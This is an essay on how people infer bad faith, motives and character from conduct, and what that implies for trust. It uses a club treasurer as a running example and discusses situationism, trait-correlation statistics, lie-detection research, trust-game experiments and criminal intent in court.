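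Davis finds evidence in how disagreements end. If one friend remembers that a concert is on Thursday, and the other has just read on the website that it is on Friday, the first gives way at once. Most arguments that people care about don't end like this, and he infers that something besides a wish for the right answer keeps them going. He imagines a factory owner and an environmentalist who argue before a regulator about whether a certain gas makes birds sad. The owner really wants to build on some wetland and the environmentalist wants to stop it, but they argue about birds because the regulator has a duty to protect birds but not wetland.

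Some readers complained that Davis had changed the subject. They said that people who urge others to assume good faith usually have a narrower kind of bad faith in mind, such as deliberate deceit, and that he hadn't shown this kind to be common. The complaint seems fair, because the examples of bad faith he took from Wikipedia are all deliberate: a false surrender under a white flag, a lawyer who knows her case is false, and a negotiator who has no intention of compromising.

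Davis (2026) applied the same approach to dishonesty in *Disagreement Comes From the Dark World*, a reply to Duncan Sabien's *Truth or Dare*. Sabien's essay is about how people who expect exploitation, or kindness, can help bring it about. It named Davis as someone who didn't understand cooperation between people who trust each other. Davis replied that cooperation works well for tasks like washing the dishes but poorly for finding out what is true.

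Davis illustrates this with Jade, who wrongly sees a fifth of grey objects as green, and Ruby, who wrongly sees a fifth of them as red. If each kindly tries to see things the other's way, they may agree that 20 per cent of the objects are green and 20 per cent are red, when all of them are grey. Davis calls such people dishonest in a "functionalist" sense, meaning that they behave as if they had some aim other than the truth, however sincere they feel. He would treat what they say like the readings of a barometer that might have the wrong labels. Davis accepts that this is reliance without trust. He writes that he doesn't want readers to trust him, only to think his arguments through and tell him what he got wrong.

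Davis is too quick, however, to infer dishonesty from lasting disagreement. He relies on a theorem of Robert Aumann's, which says roughly that ideal reasoners who start from the same probabilities cannot go on disagreeing once they know each other's conclusions. Commenters pointed out that real people start from different assumptions and rarely have time to share all their evidence. One added that two honest people will also fail to agree if one wrongly takes the other for a liar. Soares worried about this mistake in 2017. An outsider who saw only that the two people kept disagreeing couldn't tell this case from the dishonesty Davis describes.

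### Whether anyone can test the accusation

Davis saw in 2020 that his proposal might lead to ugly arguments. People tend to judge their opponents' motives harshly, so if they are allowed to attribute unconscious motives to one another, they will do it mostly to their rivals. Someone accused of lying unconsciously can't defend himself by saying he believes what he said, because the charge already allows that he is sincere.

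Davis thought this worry was plausibly correct, but he said that a person who aims at accurate beliefs isn't allowed to care whether a description is socially harmful, only whether it captures the facts concisely. Several readers rightly rejected this. People choose their words for many purposes, and a member can believe that Dan's errors are self-serving without saying so at the annual meeting.

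An accusation is easier to test if it names a motive. Davis recommended naming one in 2023, because "you are in bad faith" is too vague to move a discussion forward. "You changed the subject because you don't want to be pinned down" at least predicts that the person will change it again when the question comes up again. But he thought most people should usually stick to the arguments, because few can discuss motives well. In practice this is close to Soares's advice from 2017, though Soares wanted people to presume good intentions rather than treat intentions as off topic, as Davis advised.

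But an accuser can also rescue a failed accusation by looking for a motive beyond the person's present circumstances. In the discussion of Soares's 2023 post, a reader asked Davis about tantrums at work, which resist correction but rarely do the person any good. Davis answered that tantrums can work because other people give way to avoid them, and that if they don't work in modern offices, they probably did in the conditions in which humans evolved. That may be true of tantrums, but an accuser who can look for a benefit anywhere in human prehistory will nearly always find one, and the objection about vitamin D then applies again.

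A reviewer of Davis's 2023 post thought he had overlooked the purpose of the advice to assume good faith. People in a conflict tend to magnify each other's mistakes, and each reaction makes the next one worse. Assuming good faith can interrupt this cycle. The reviewer added that it doesn't require people to believe anything false, only to remember that they may have misread the other person.

### Whom to exclude, correct or forgive

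The members of Dan's club can protect their money without settling any of this. Eleven errors in one direction are reason enough to have someone else check his claims, whether or not he knew what he was doing. Soares's later advice seems right here, but it is less safe when the remedy is severe, because asking an honest treasurer for receipts does him little harm, while expelling him does a great deal.

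Whether a person knew he was causing harm matters more when the question is whether he can change. A commenter on Soares's 2023 post used to race bicycles with a man who behaved outrageously. The man once accepted a drink from a rider on another team, then threw the bottle into a ditch while it was still half full. He received a severe penalty and nearly lost his place on the team, but the person who had to decide was so baffled that he talked to the man first. The man had not understood how badly he was breaking the sport's norms. He seemed genuinely sorry and behaved much better afterward. The penalty may have helped too, but the commenter thought the man's confusion had been an essential part of the problem. Anyone who looked only at the pattern of harm would have called him a malefactor and might never have learned that he was confused.

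Davis grants that consciousness makes a difference. He wrote in 2023 that biased people will often yield to a good enough argument, whereas conscious liars keep lying until someone catches them in front of an audience with power over them. Neumeister reports that the trial judge said Bankman-Fried repeatedly committed perjury on the witness stand. If the judge was right, Bankman-Fried kept lying even after he was caught in that way.

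If Davis is right about this, conscious intent matters to observers because it helps them predict what a warning will achieve. His concession also makes algorithmic intent harder to distinguish from honest error. Resistance to correction was supposed to separate the two, but people with unconscious biases seem to fall somewhere between liars and people who make honest mistakes.

The generalisation may not hold for everyone. A cheat who realises he has been found out knows what to stop doing, but someone who has deceived himself may sincerely reject the same warning. These writers offer only anecdotes and general reasoning about which response is more common.

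The members can at least tell Dan about the errors and see how he responds. A commenter on Davis's 2026 post made a similar suggestion about Ruby. When computer analysis shows that the pictures are grey, one Ruby might say "oh, my bad", while another might change the subject or fly into a rage. A Ruby who apologises might then trust her eye for colour less, or she might soon go back to seeing red in the pictures. If Dan asks a colleague to check his totals from now on, the members have good reason to keep him. If the errors stop for three months and then return, they have less reason to. If the errors become harder to find, that is some evidence that he knows about them, because people seldom hide errors they haven't noticed.

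What Dan knew matters most for forgiveness. If resentment is a response to ill will or indifference, as Strawson thought, members who believe Dan fooled himself have less to resent, though they may still resent how little care he took with their money. What he knew also affects the lesson for other clubs. They should vet the people they appoint more carefully if Dan was a thief from the start, but if he was sincere, they should have someone else check the expenses even of treasurers who would never knowingly cheat.

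## Whether people have dispositions stable enough to trust

Ben has kept careful books for three years, and the members of his club hope he will also leave the reserve fund alone. They assume that carefulness is part of his character and will last in a situation he hasn't faced before. Gilbert Harman, in a 1999 article, and John Doris, in his 2002 book *Lack of Character*, argued that psychological experiments give good reason to doubt that most people's traits carry over in this way. If they are right, the members should worry more about the circumstances they put Ben in than about his character.

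### The situationist challenge

Doris called people stable if they behave the same way repeatedly in similar situations, and consistent if they also do so across very different ones. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Moral Character* (2016), a temperate person is moderate every time she eats out, and also when she drinks and when she eats alone at home. Doris accepted that people are often stable and can have "local" traits, such as courage when sailing in rough weather with friends. But he denied that most people have the broad, consistent traits that words like "courageous" and "compassionate" seem to describe.

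Doris and Harman relied mainly on studies of helping. In one, participants heard a crash and a woman's scream from the next room. Seventy per cent of those who were alone tried to help, compared with 7 per cent of those sitting with a stranger who didn't react. In another, 88 per cent of people who had just found a dime in a phone booth helped someone pick up dropped papers, but only 4 per cent of those who hadn't found one did. Harman and Doris thought that compassionate people wouldn't be so easily swayed by a coin or an impassive stranger. Doris conceded that a few people might be virtuous all the same. In *Persons, Situations, and Virtue Ethics* (1998), he had hoped only to raise a suspicion about Aristotle's picture of character, though he also wrote that people typically lack character. Harman blamed the ordinary belief in character on a habit of overlooking circumstances, but Clarke,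 in *The fundamental attribution error and Harman's case against character traits*, doubts that this habit is as common in everyday life as the laboratory results suggest.

The challenge is most serious for Potter's idea of full trustworthiness, a virtue that a person shows towards everyone. It is less serious for Kelp and Simion's account, because being trustworthy about doing the dishes, for example, is already close to a local trait.

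### Cheating schoolchildren and hurried seminarians

The oldest evidence comes from a study of honesty in the 1920s, in which Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave about 11,000 American schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal with no apparent risk of being caught. For example, they collected a test, secretly recorded the answers, and then returned the papers with a key so that the children could mark their own work. In *Studies in Deceit* (1928), they reported that children who cheated in one kind of test were only slightly more likely than others to cheat in a different kind. The average correlation was about 0.23, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. But the children were much more predictable when the situation was nearly the same. Copying from an answer key correlated at about 0.8 with copying from a key on a similar test six months later.

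In *The Generality of Honesty Reconsidered* (1963), Roger Burton reanalysed the data using only the more reliable tests. He found a general tendency towards honesty or dishonesty that accounted for roughly 35 to 43 per cent of the variation. This is compatible with the original result. If six tests all correlate with one another at 0.23, the best single summary of them accounts for (1 + 5 × 0.23) / 6 of the variation, or about 36 per cent. The children did differ in general honesty, but a single test was a poor measure of it.

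In the best-known study in the debate, *From Jerusalem to Jericho*, Darley and Batson (1973) asked students at Princeton Theological Seminary to prepare a short talk and then walk to another building to record it. Some were to speak on the parable of the Good Samaritan, and others on jobs for seminary graduates. An assistant told some students that they were late, some that they should go straight over, and some that they had a few minutes to spare. On the way, each student passed a man slumped in a doorway, who coughed and groaned. A few of those going to talk about the Good Samaritan stepped over him. Some kind of help was offered by 63 per cent of the students with time to spare, 45 per cent of those told to go straight over, and 10 per cent of those who were late.

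The study included only 40 students, and the percentages represent five of eight, ten of 22 and one of ten. One more helper would have doubled the figure for the late group. Of the students with the parable to discuss, 53 per cent helped, compared with 29 per cent of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but with so few students even a large effect might not have been. The study therefore didn't show that thinking about the parable made no difference, though it is famous for that finding. Anthony Greenwald reanalysed the figures in 1975 and concluded that they favoured an effect.

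A further problem with using the study against character is that Darley and Batson observed each student only once, so they couldn't tell whether the students who were more helpful that day would also have been more helpful on another. The late students were hurrying because somebody was waiting for them. Darley and Batson thought that "conflict, rather than callousness" could explain why some of them didn't stop, and that others hadn't taken in what they were seeing until afterwards. Batson and other colleagues tested the first explanation in 1978 and found that people in a hurry usually stopped if they believed their errand mattered little. A late student who walked past the man let down a stranger, but he was being reliable towards the person waiting for him.

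Some of the other experiments have fared worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the dime study has had replication problems, though other research on mood and helping found a similar pattern. Researchers who watched 219 security-camera recordings of public aggression found that at least one bystander intervened in 91 per cent of the incidents. But a typical incident had about 16 bystanders and fewer than four of them stepped in, so a victim had good reason to expect help from somebody but not from any particular passer-by.

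### Mischel's ceiling

Walter Mischel's *Personality and Assessment* (1968) made the general case that traits are poor predictors of conduct. When psychologists measure a trait, usually with a questionnaire, and then observe what people do in a particular situation, the correlation is seldom above about 0.3. If half of a group score high on an honesty scale and half of the group later cheat, a correlation of 0.3 means that 35 per cent of the high scorers cheat, compared with 65 per cent of the low scorers. An insurer with thousands of customers could make money from that difference, but it is a poor basis for choosing one treasurer.

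Mischel's ceiling has held up reasonably well for single acts, although Richard Nisbett later put it nearer 0.4. But knowing one fact about the situation may be no more useful than knowing one fact about the person. In Darley and Batson's study, the correlation between hurry and helping was 0.37 in size, only a little above Mischel's figure. In 1983, David Funder and Daniel Ozer likewise converted the results of several famous experiments to correlations and got values around 0.4.

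### Averages and single acts

Seymour Epstein replied to Mischel in 1979 that one act is a poor sample of a person's behaviour, much as one exam question is a poor sample of what a student knows. He had students record their feelings and behaviour daily for several weeks. One day's record predicted another's poorly, but averages over a couple of weeks often correlated with each other at about 0.8.

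The improvement follows from a standard formula. If single acts correlate at r, the average of k acts correlates with the average of another k acts at kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). With r at 0.2 and 20 acts, the correlation is 20 × 0.2 / (1 + 19 × 0.2), or about 0.83. Passing influences, such as a headache or a missed bus, make some acts better and others worse, so they largely cancel out over 20 acts, while whatever is constant about the person remains.

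But a member who is about to give Ben the password to the reserve fund wants to predict a single act. Averaging Ben's past acts reduces the noise in his record but not in what he does next. If r is the correlation between two single acts, the correlation between an average of k past acts and one further act is r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)r)). This rises much more slowly with k than the correlation between two averages of k acts.

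| Past acts averaged | Correlation with an average of equally many later acts | Correlation with one later act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.41 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.44 |

The last column can't exceed the square root of 0.2, about 0.45, however long the record. A shopkeeper who gives a regular customer credit every week can still do well by judging character, because her income depends on the average and a few bad weeks won't ruin her. Judging character helps less when someone hands their life savings to an adviser, because they get only one result.

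The formula also assumes that the later acts come from the same mix of situations as the earlier ones. Mischel and Philip Peake made a similar point in 1982, arguing that Epstein had mostly averaged the same behaviour over time, which shows stability but not consistency across situations. Among students at Carleton College, they found that different kinds of conscientious behaviour, such as attending class and keeping a tidy room, correlated at only about 0.13, even after they had averaged each kind over several occasions. By the same formula, an average over 20 such kinds of behaviour would still correlate at about 0.75 with an average over 20 others. So general conscientiousness may well exist, but seeing it clearly takes twenty kinds of behaviour, and the club has seen only one from Ben.

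William Fleeson (2001) offered a way to accept both sides' findings. He asked people to report several times a day, over two or three weeks, how they were behaving at that moment, such as how talkative or hardworking they were. Most people moved through nearly the whole range, but their averages hardly changed from week to week, and people who varied a lot one week tended to vary a lot the next. Fleeson proposed that a trait is a distribution of behaviour, with a typical level and a spread. For trust, the spread can matter more than the average. A treasurer who is always fairly careful may be safer than one who is usually meticulous but has a terrible week every couple of years. A three-week study is unlikely to include such a rare lapse.

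Others have looked for consistency in narrower traits. Mischel himself, working with Yuichi Shoda and others, observed children at a summer camp and found patterns that recurred over the weeks. One child might become aggressive when an adult warned him but not when other children teased him, and another might do the reverse. Hartshorne and May's answer-key copiers showed the same narrow consistency. Since people usually trust someone to do something in particular, a trait confined to that matter is often enough. But it is hard to know where the trait stops applying, as with Ben and the reserve fund.

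### Guilt-proneness

A club that can't watch a candidate for years might hope to measure a trait instead. Levine, Bitterly and colleagues proposed guilt-proneness, the tendency to expect to feel bad about doing wrong, in *Who Is Trustworthy?* (2018). One item on their questionnaires asks people to imagine breaking the photocopier at work and leaving without telling anyone, and to rate how likely they would be to feel bad.

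In one study, 401 people learned that a partner had passed them a dollar, which had grown to $2.50. They could keep it all or return half. Among the quarter who scored highest on the scale with items like the photocopier one, 65 per cent returned money, compared with 36 per cent of the lowest quarter. Another study tested honesty in 399 people. Participants knew that a jar held an even amount of money and had to tell a partner whether the amount was odd or even. They gained if the partner believed a lie, and the partner had to pay to check. About 82 per cent of the most guilt-prone quarter told the truth, compared with 57 per cent of the least guilt-prone.

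Comparing the top and bottom quarters makes the relationship look stronger than it is. Across all participants, guilt-proneness correlated with returning money at 0.23 in the first of these studies and 0.17 in a smaller laboratory version, and with telling the truth at 0.16. All three figures are well below Mischel's ceiling. The researchers say that guilt-proneness predicts trustworthiness better than the five broad traits psychologists usually measure. In the coin-jar study, agreeableness correlated with honesty almost as strongly, at 0.15, but guilt-proneness was the better predictor when the researchers analysed all the traits together. Each participant also made only one decision, for very little money. Epstein's argument suggests that guilt-proneness might predict a run of such decisions better, but these studies can't test that.

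Levine and colleagues report that guilt-prone people aren't more generous in general, but behave especially well when they are responsible for how someone else fares. They contrast this with honesty–humility, a trait whose link with returning money seems to come from a general kindness that has little to do with being trusted. If they are right, guilt-proneness is close to what Jones means by trustworthiness, since she thinks a trustworthy person treats another's reliance as a reason to act.

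Independent replications of the guilt-proneness result are hard to find, but work on related traits points in a similar direction. Heck, Thielmann and colleagues (2018), in *Who lies?*, reanalysed 16 studies with about 5,000 participants and found that people who scored higher on honesty–humility cheated less. Agreeable people also cheated less, but agreeableness didn't improve predictions that already included honesty–humility. In *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, participants played 30 rounds as the person holding someone else's money, and those with stronger psychopathic traits were less moved by guilt and less trustworthy. These games may not measure anything lasting, though. *Trust Games and Beyond*, a review, describes the evidence on their stability as mixed and notes that results can depend on how the experimenter describes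 the game. A club also couldn't just give candidates the questionnaire, because anyone who wanted the job would know which answers to give.

### Whether trust could survive without character

Harman and Doris thought that morality could do without broad character traits, but D'Cruz argues that trust could not. Doris advises a married person to refuse dinner with a flirtatious colleague, because candlelight and wine may overcome a sincere wish to be faithful. D'Cruz calls this hedging and thinks a convinced situationist would have to hedge against everyone. In his example, Ingrid has promised her dinner guests macaroons, and Seth has promised her not to eat the last few. D'Cruz says that Ingrid doesn't trust Seth if she buys ice cream on the way home in case he eats them.

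A situationist could suggest that Ingrid trust Seth only in the narrow matters where he has a good record. D'Cruz replies that situationists aren't entitled even to this. If a dime or the noise of a lawnmower can change what people do, nobody can say in advance which circumstances would make Seth unreliable. And trusting him unless something on a long, unknown list happens isn't really trust. D'Cruz also thinks trust covers circumstances the trustor doesn't expect. Parents don't trust a babysitter who would neglect their child if her friends came round, even if her friends live in another country and almost certainly won't come.

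The babysitter example is strong, and it explains why members who are certain that the audits will continue might still refuse to say they trust Carl. The macaroon example is weaker, because ice cream is cheap and Ingrid could buy some for her guests' sake and still feel let down if she came home to an empty plate. Many precautions, like the insurance a parent buys before lending the car, protect the trustor against a loss without showing that she expects one.

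D'Cruz also infers too quickly from what people do to what they can do. He plausibly says that Ingrid couldn't feel betrayed if she believed that people lack the capacity to be consistent, but experiments mostly measure how often people do something. Nine of the ten late seminarians walked on, and those who had noticed that the man might be ill could have stopped. People often resent conduct they know is common, such as failing to return borrowed books. Moreover, on Hawley's account, Ingrid has grounds to feel betrayed because Seth broke a commitment, whatever she believes about human character.

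People can be reliable even when the correlation between their conduct on one occasion and the next is low. Suppose that everyone in a town returns borrowed umbrellas 95 per cent of the time, and that the lapses are random. Knowing whether someone returned the last umbrella wouldn't help predict whether they will return the next, so the correlation would be zero, but anyone could still reasonably lend an umbrella to anyone else. A correlation measures how well conduct distinguishes one person from another. Someone deciding whether to lend also needs to know how people behave on the whole, and in ordinary circumstances they often behave well enough. The situationists' stronger evidence is therefore the experiments in which most people behaved badly, such as Stanley Milgram's, where 65 per cent of participants obeyed instructions to give what they believed were dangerous electric shocks.

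D'Cruz doesn't claim to have refuted situationism, since an unwelcome theory can be true. He argues that its defenders can either accept that it would change morality radically or make local traits broader and easier to recognise, but the second option makes the theory much less interesting. That option fits the evidence better, because Hartshorne and May's children were predictable in situations that any teacher could have described beforehand. Someone who knew this would be cautious about unfamiliar situations but wouldn't have to give up trusting people.

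Someone who gives up counting on others might even do harm. D'Cruz points out that the thought "she is counting on me" has less force when she has arranged never to count on anybody. He and Rachel Cohon add, in *Promises and Consistency* (2017), that people who think human beings lack consistency can't make promises in good faith, because they would have to doubt that they could keep them. This seems right about a total lack of consistency, but much less so about the partial lack that the experiments reveal.

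### Whether motives are any steadier

Doris suggested that people could assess the motives behind particular acts instead of assessing character. An act can be courageous if the person thought it mattered more than their own safety, even if they would never do anything like it again. D'Cruz answers that this won't work for trustworthiness, because trustworthiness is by definition a disposition. Someone who trusts Anna because she cares about the members needs her to go on caring.

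There isn't much evidence that motives are more stable than traits. Some come and go with the situation. The psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, think that people who ignored the scream from the next room were afraid of embarrassing themselves in front of the stranger. The stranger's presence brought on this motive. Darley and Batson's questionnaires also dealt largely with motives, asking whether students were religious for what it would gain them, for its own sake, or as part of a search for meaning. None of these predicted who would stop, although a study of 40 people would detect only a strong relationship.

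People's feelings at the time may be a better guide to their conduct. Levine and colleagues asked participants how responsible they felt for their partner, and the answers correlated with trustworthy behaviour at 0.44 in the laboratory trust game and 0.51 in the coin-jar study, far more strongly than guilt-proneness did. But everyone in the coin-jar study gave these ratings after deciding whether to lie, and people who have just lied to a partner have a reason to say they felt little responsibility for that partner. A trustor also has to decide whether to trust someone before the feeling exists.

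Motives could still be steadier than the conduct they produce. The philosopher Rachana Kamtekar argues that behaviour that looks inconsistent to an observer can make sense given the person's own values and plans. The seminarian who hurried past the sick man may have wanted not to let people down, and if he had had more time, the same wish might have made him stop. He would then be more consistent than he looked, but to predict what he would do, we would also have to know whom he would put first. Like Davis's claims about unconscious aims, the suggestion is hard to test. And even if Anna's concern for the members never wavers, it could still lead her to lend their savings to one of them.

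## How people and courts infer motives from conduct

Club members can't observe a treasurer's motives, so they have to infer what he meant to do and what sort of person he is from accounts, minutes and occasional acts of kindness. Psychologists have studied how people make such inferences since the 1940s. Courts have made them for much longer, and have rules about which ones a jury may draw.

### From an act to an intention to a trait

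In 1965 Edward Jones and Keith Davis proposed a theory of correspondent inference. An observer first decides whether the person intended what happened. According to Simply Psychology's *Attribution Theory*, this means judging whether the person could cause it and knew that it was likely. The observer then infers the person's motive by comparing the act with the alternatives the person turned down. Suppose a treasurer moves the club's money to a new bank. If the two banks differ only in that his brother manages the new one, the members can guess his motive. If the new bank also pays more interest, they can be less sure.

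The last step is to decide whether the intention reflects a lasting trait. The inference is "correspondent" if the trait matches the act, as when people see someone dominate a meeting and conclude that he is domineering. *The Attribution of Attitudes* (Jones and Harris, 1967) explains that observers learn most when the person seems to have acted freely and did something that few others would have done. Carl's honest bookkeeping meets neither condition, because the auditor leaves him little choice and almost anyone would keep honest books under audit. The members would learn more if he pointed out an error in his own favour that the auditor had missed.

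Bertram Malle, another psychologist, thinks this approach misses that people usually explain intentional acts by giving the person's reasons. One member might say that Carl balanced the books because the auditor was coming, and another that he did it because he didn't want to get caught. These explanations give two halves of the same reason, a belief and a desire, although the first seems to be about Carl's situation and the second about Carl. Malle treats traits and upbringing as background that helps explain how someone came to have their reasons. Knowing the reason is often more useful to a trustor than knowing the trait, because "Carl is afraid of the auditor" hints at what would make him stop and "Carl is careful" doesn't.

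Malle also tested the textbook claim that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's by their character. His 2006 meta-analysis of 173 studies found almost no difference, on average, between how people explained their own behaviour and how they explained other people's. The expected difference appeared for bad events but was reversed for good ones. People seem to blame circumstances for their own failures, take credit for their successes, and treat others less generously. If so, Dan will probably blame his expense errors on a confusing form, and the members will probably blame his character.

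### Essays written to order

Jones and Harris tested whether observers make enough allowance for constraints on conduct. They gave 51 students at Duke University a short essay about Fidel Castro's Cuba, which they presented as another student's answer in a politics exam. They told some of the students that the writer had been free to choose which side to argue, and others that he had been assigned a side. The students then estimated the writer's real attitude on a scale from 10 (strongly against Castro) to 70 (strongly in favour).

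| | Pro-Castro essay | Anti-Castro essay | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writer chose the side | 59.6 | 17.4 | 42.2 |
| Exam set the side | 44.1 | 22.9 | 21.2 |

If the exam set the side, the side is almost no evidence about the writer, and the difference in the bottom row should be close to zero. Readers made some allowance for this, but about half of the difference remained. In a second experiment, with speeches for a college debate, the difference also fell by about half, from 34.8 to 17.6, when the team's adviser had assigned the side. Readers recognized that the debater had little choice. Those who read an assigned pro-Castro speech rated the debater's freedom at about 2 on average, on a scale where 7 meant complete freedom. Readers who had just had to write an assigned speech themselves made no more allowance than the others.

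The finding is secure. Carleton College's *Possible Explanations* notes that researchers have replicated it with this design for more than 30 years. It is less clear how serious a mistake the readers made. Jones and Harris pointed out that a debater who hated his side could have refused to argue it, and that someone who argues well for Castro on demand may have some sympathy for the arguments. The experimenters also invented the writers, so there were no real attitudes to check the estimates against. A score of 44 doesn't mean readers thought the writer supported Castro, because the scale had no true midpoint.

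In his case against character, Harman said that people overlook circumstances. These readers noticed the circumstances but probably gave them too little weight. Members who know all about the audits could make the same mistake with Carl by giving him some credit for honesty he has never had to show.

### Catching a lie

The members could also ask Carl whether he would steal from them, but they would have trouble judging his answer. Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined results from 206 reports in which 24,483 people judged, without special training or equipment, whether strangers were lying. The participants were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with about 50 per cent for guessing. They recognised 61 per cent of true statements but only 47 per cent of lies.

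The average club member's ability to detect lies is almost useless for interviewing candidates. If one in ten statements candidates make is a lie, the member's judgement that a particular statement is a lie raises the chance that it is one from 10 per cent to only about 12 per cent.

Experience doesn't seem to help people detect lies. In 19 studies, people whose work exposes them to lies, such as police officers, judges and auditors, did no better than other people who heard the same statements. Having seen the speaker before slightly raised accuracy, from about 52 to 56 per cent. People who could see but not hear the speaker did hardly better than chance. Speakers who badly wanted to be believed tended to look less honest, whether or not they were lying.

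People may fail to detect lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because liars give few signs. *Why do lie-catchers fail?* (2011) compared these explanations in four meta-analyses and mostly supported the second. Liars and honest people behave so similarly that even a perfect observer would have little evidence to tell them apart.

But these experiments left out much of what people normally rely on. The judges had to decide on the spot about strangers, who often had little reason to lie except that an experimenter had asked them to. Bond and DePaulo note that people describing how they discovered a real lie rarely mention how the liar behaved while telling it. They usually found out days, weeks or months later, from physical evidence or from somebody else. So the members would do better to check Carl's bank statements than to watch how he behaves. Even a perfect lie detector would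 clear Dan if he believes his expense claims are correct.

### The motives of rivals

People are also likely to judge a person's motives differently when they are in conflict with that person. In *Motive attribution asymmetry for love vs. hate drives intractable conflict*, Waytz, Young and Ginges (2014) asked 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate how far one of the two parties was motivated to engage in political conflict by love for its own side and by hatred of the other side. Two more studies asked 497 Israelis and 1,266 Palestinians similar questions about support for violence. The table shows the average ratings, with higher numbers for stronger motives.

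| Raters | Own side: love | Own side: hate | Other side: love | Other side: hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats and Republicans | 4.47 | 3.63 | 3.53 | 4.56 |
| Israelis | 3.10 | 2.30 | 2.23 | 3.27 |
| Palestinians | 3.34 | 3.29 | 2.77 | 3.45 |

All the groups thought their own side acted more from love than from hate, though among Palestinians the difference was tiny. All thought the reverse about their opponents. Waytz and colleagues call this pattern a bias, by which they mean a tendency in how people answer, not necessarily an error. Still, Democrats and Republicans can't both be right about themselves and each other. The ratings don't show who is wrong, and both sides may be flattering themselves.

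Among 498 Israelis in another study, those who put more weight on hatred as a motive for Palestinians were less willing to negotiate. The correlation was weak, at −0.23, and people who already opposed negotiating may have been more inclined to see hatred.

The last study tried to change people's judgements by offering some of its 331 American participants money for accuracy about the other party. Participants who weren't offered money rated the other party's hate at 5.27 and its love at 3.89. Those who were offered it rated hate at 4.35 and love at 4.70, close to how participants described their own parties. They may only have been guessing how their opponents would describe themselves. But the offer also made them slightly more optimistic about reaching an agreement, so it seems to have affected more than the ratings.

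These results give some support to Soares's worry that people see malice too readily, at least in their opponents. But they concern whole groups, and a club member judging one treasurer has much more specific evidence. The risk of this mistake is greatest if the club has split into factions and the treasurer belongs to one of them.

### Games in which the outcome stays the same

The studies of trust repair did not settle whether people care about motives for their own sake or only because motives help predict what someone will do next. Economists have come closer to an answer with games that people play only once, so players have no future dealings to predict. These experiments keep the outcome of the first player's move the same but vary whether that player chose it.

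*Positive reciprocity and intentions in trust games* (McCabe, Rigdon and Smith, 2003) reports an experiment with two versions of a game. In one, the first player could end the game with a safe payment for both players or let the second player decide. The second player could then cooperate, which left both better off than the safe payment, or take more at the first player's expense. In the other version, the first player had to let the second player decide. The second player faced the same choice in both versions, but about two thirds cooperated when the first player had chosen to trust them, and only about a third when the first player had no choice.

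Cox and Deck (2006) report a similar result in *Assigning Intentions when Actions are Unobservable*. In their game, the safe option paid each player $10. If the first player gave it up, the second could either take $25 and leave the first $15, or take all $40. Second players shared the money in 21 of 33 cases when their partners had chosen to trust them, and in 7 of 20 when a coin toss had made the first move.

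They also tried a version in which the first player's choice had a one-in-four chance of being reversed. The second player knew this but couldn't tell whether it had happened. Of 20 second players, 11 shared, which isn't significantly different from the ordinary game, although a sample this small could easily miss a real drop. The second players seem to have readily given their partners the benefit of the doubt. Only 34 per cent of first players chose to trust, so when a second player got to decide, there was about a 60 per cent chance that the partner had meant to trust them.

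Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2008), in *Testing theories of fairness*, studied harm as well as kindness, using 112 students in Zurich. Each player started with 12 points. The first player could take up to six points from the second, or give up to six, which the experimenters tripled. The second could then reward the first, or spend points on punishment, each of which took three points from the first. For some pairs the first player chose the move, and for others the experimenters chose it by rolling dice in front of the second player. The dice gave each move about the same probability as human players had in an earlier experiment, so they were about as fair as a person.

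Second players deducted an average of 8.1 points from the first player as punishment for choosing to take six points, but only 1.4 when dice had decided the same loss. They rewarded a gift of six points with an average of 6.6 points when the first player had chosen it and 1.4 when dice had decided it. With dice, 30 per cent of second players never rewarded or punished anyone, whereas every second player did one or the other when the first player chose.

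Earlier experiments had found little sign that intentions affect how people return kindness. Falk and colleagues suggest that this was partly because the first players could be more or less kind but never hurtful. Their own method may overstate the effect of intentions. The second players had to say in advance how they would respond to each possible move, and people may react more strongly to a bad roll of the dice once it has cost them money.

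Still, the games are good evidence that people respond to what they think another person meant to do, even when they gain nothing by it. They support Jones's idea that a trustee can treat someone's reliance as a reason to act, and the suggestion that trusting people openly can make them more trustworthy. A treasurer may feel more bound by members who chose to rely on him than by members whose constitution requires them to give the money to whoever holds the post.

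The experiments offer less support for Baier's view that trust rests on goodwill, because they compared chosen moves with unchosen ones, not kind motives with selfish ones. A first player who gives up a safe $10 may simply be hoping for $15. The second players may have been responding to being relied on, whatever the first player's motive.

### Guilty minds in court

Most serious crimes require a guilty mind as well as a harmful act. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced criminal law in many American states, distinguishes four levels of fault, from most to least serious: acting with the purpose of causing a result, knowing that it will happen, recklessly ignoring the risk of it, and negligently failing to notice the risk. Prosecutors rarely have a confession that settles the level, so juries usually infer it from what the defendant did and the circumstances.

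The circumstances can also help the defendant. In *Morissette v. United States* (1952), a scrap dealer had taken rusting bomb casings from an Air Force practice range and sold them at an $84 profit. He had collected them openly in daylight, and said he thought the Air Force had abandoned them. The trial judge, who thought the taking itself showed intent, wouldn't let the jury consider this. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction. The jury might well have inferred a guilty mind from the taking, but it had to be free to believe the dealer.

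The Court applied the same principle to a killing in *Sandstrom v. Montana* (1979). David Sandstrom admitted killing a woman but denied doing it "purposely or knowingly", as the charge of deliberate homicide required. The judge told the jurors that the law presumes people intend the ordinary consequences of their voluntary acts. The Supreme Court held that the jurors might have thought they had to find intent once they knew what he had done, or that Sandstrom had to disprove it. Either reading would have relieved the state of having to prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt. Jurors may still reason that people usually intend the ordinary consequences of their acts, but they must decide whether the particular defendant did.

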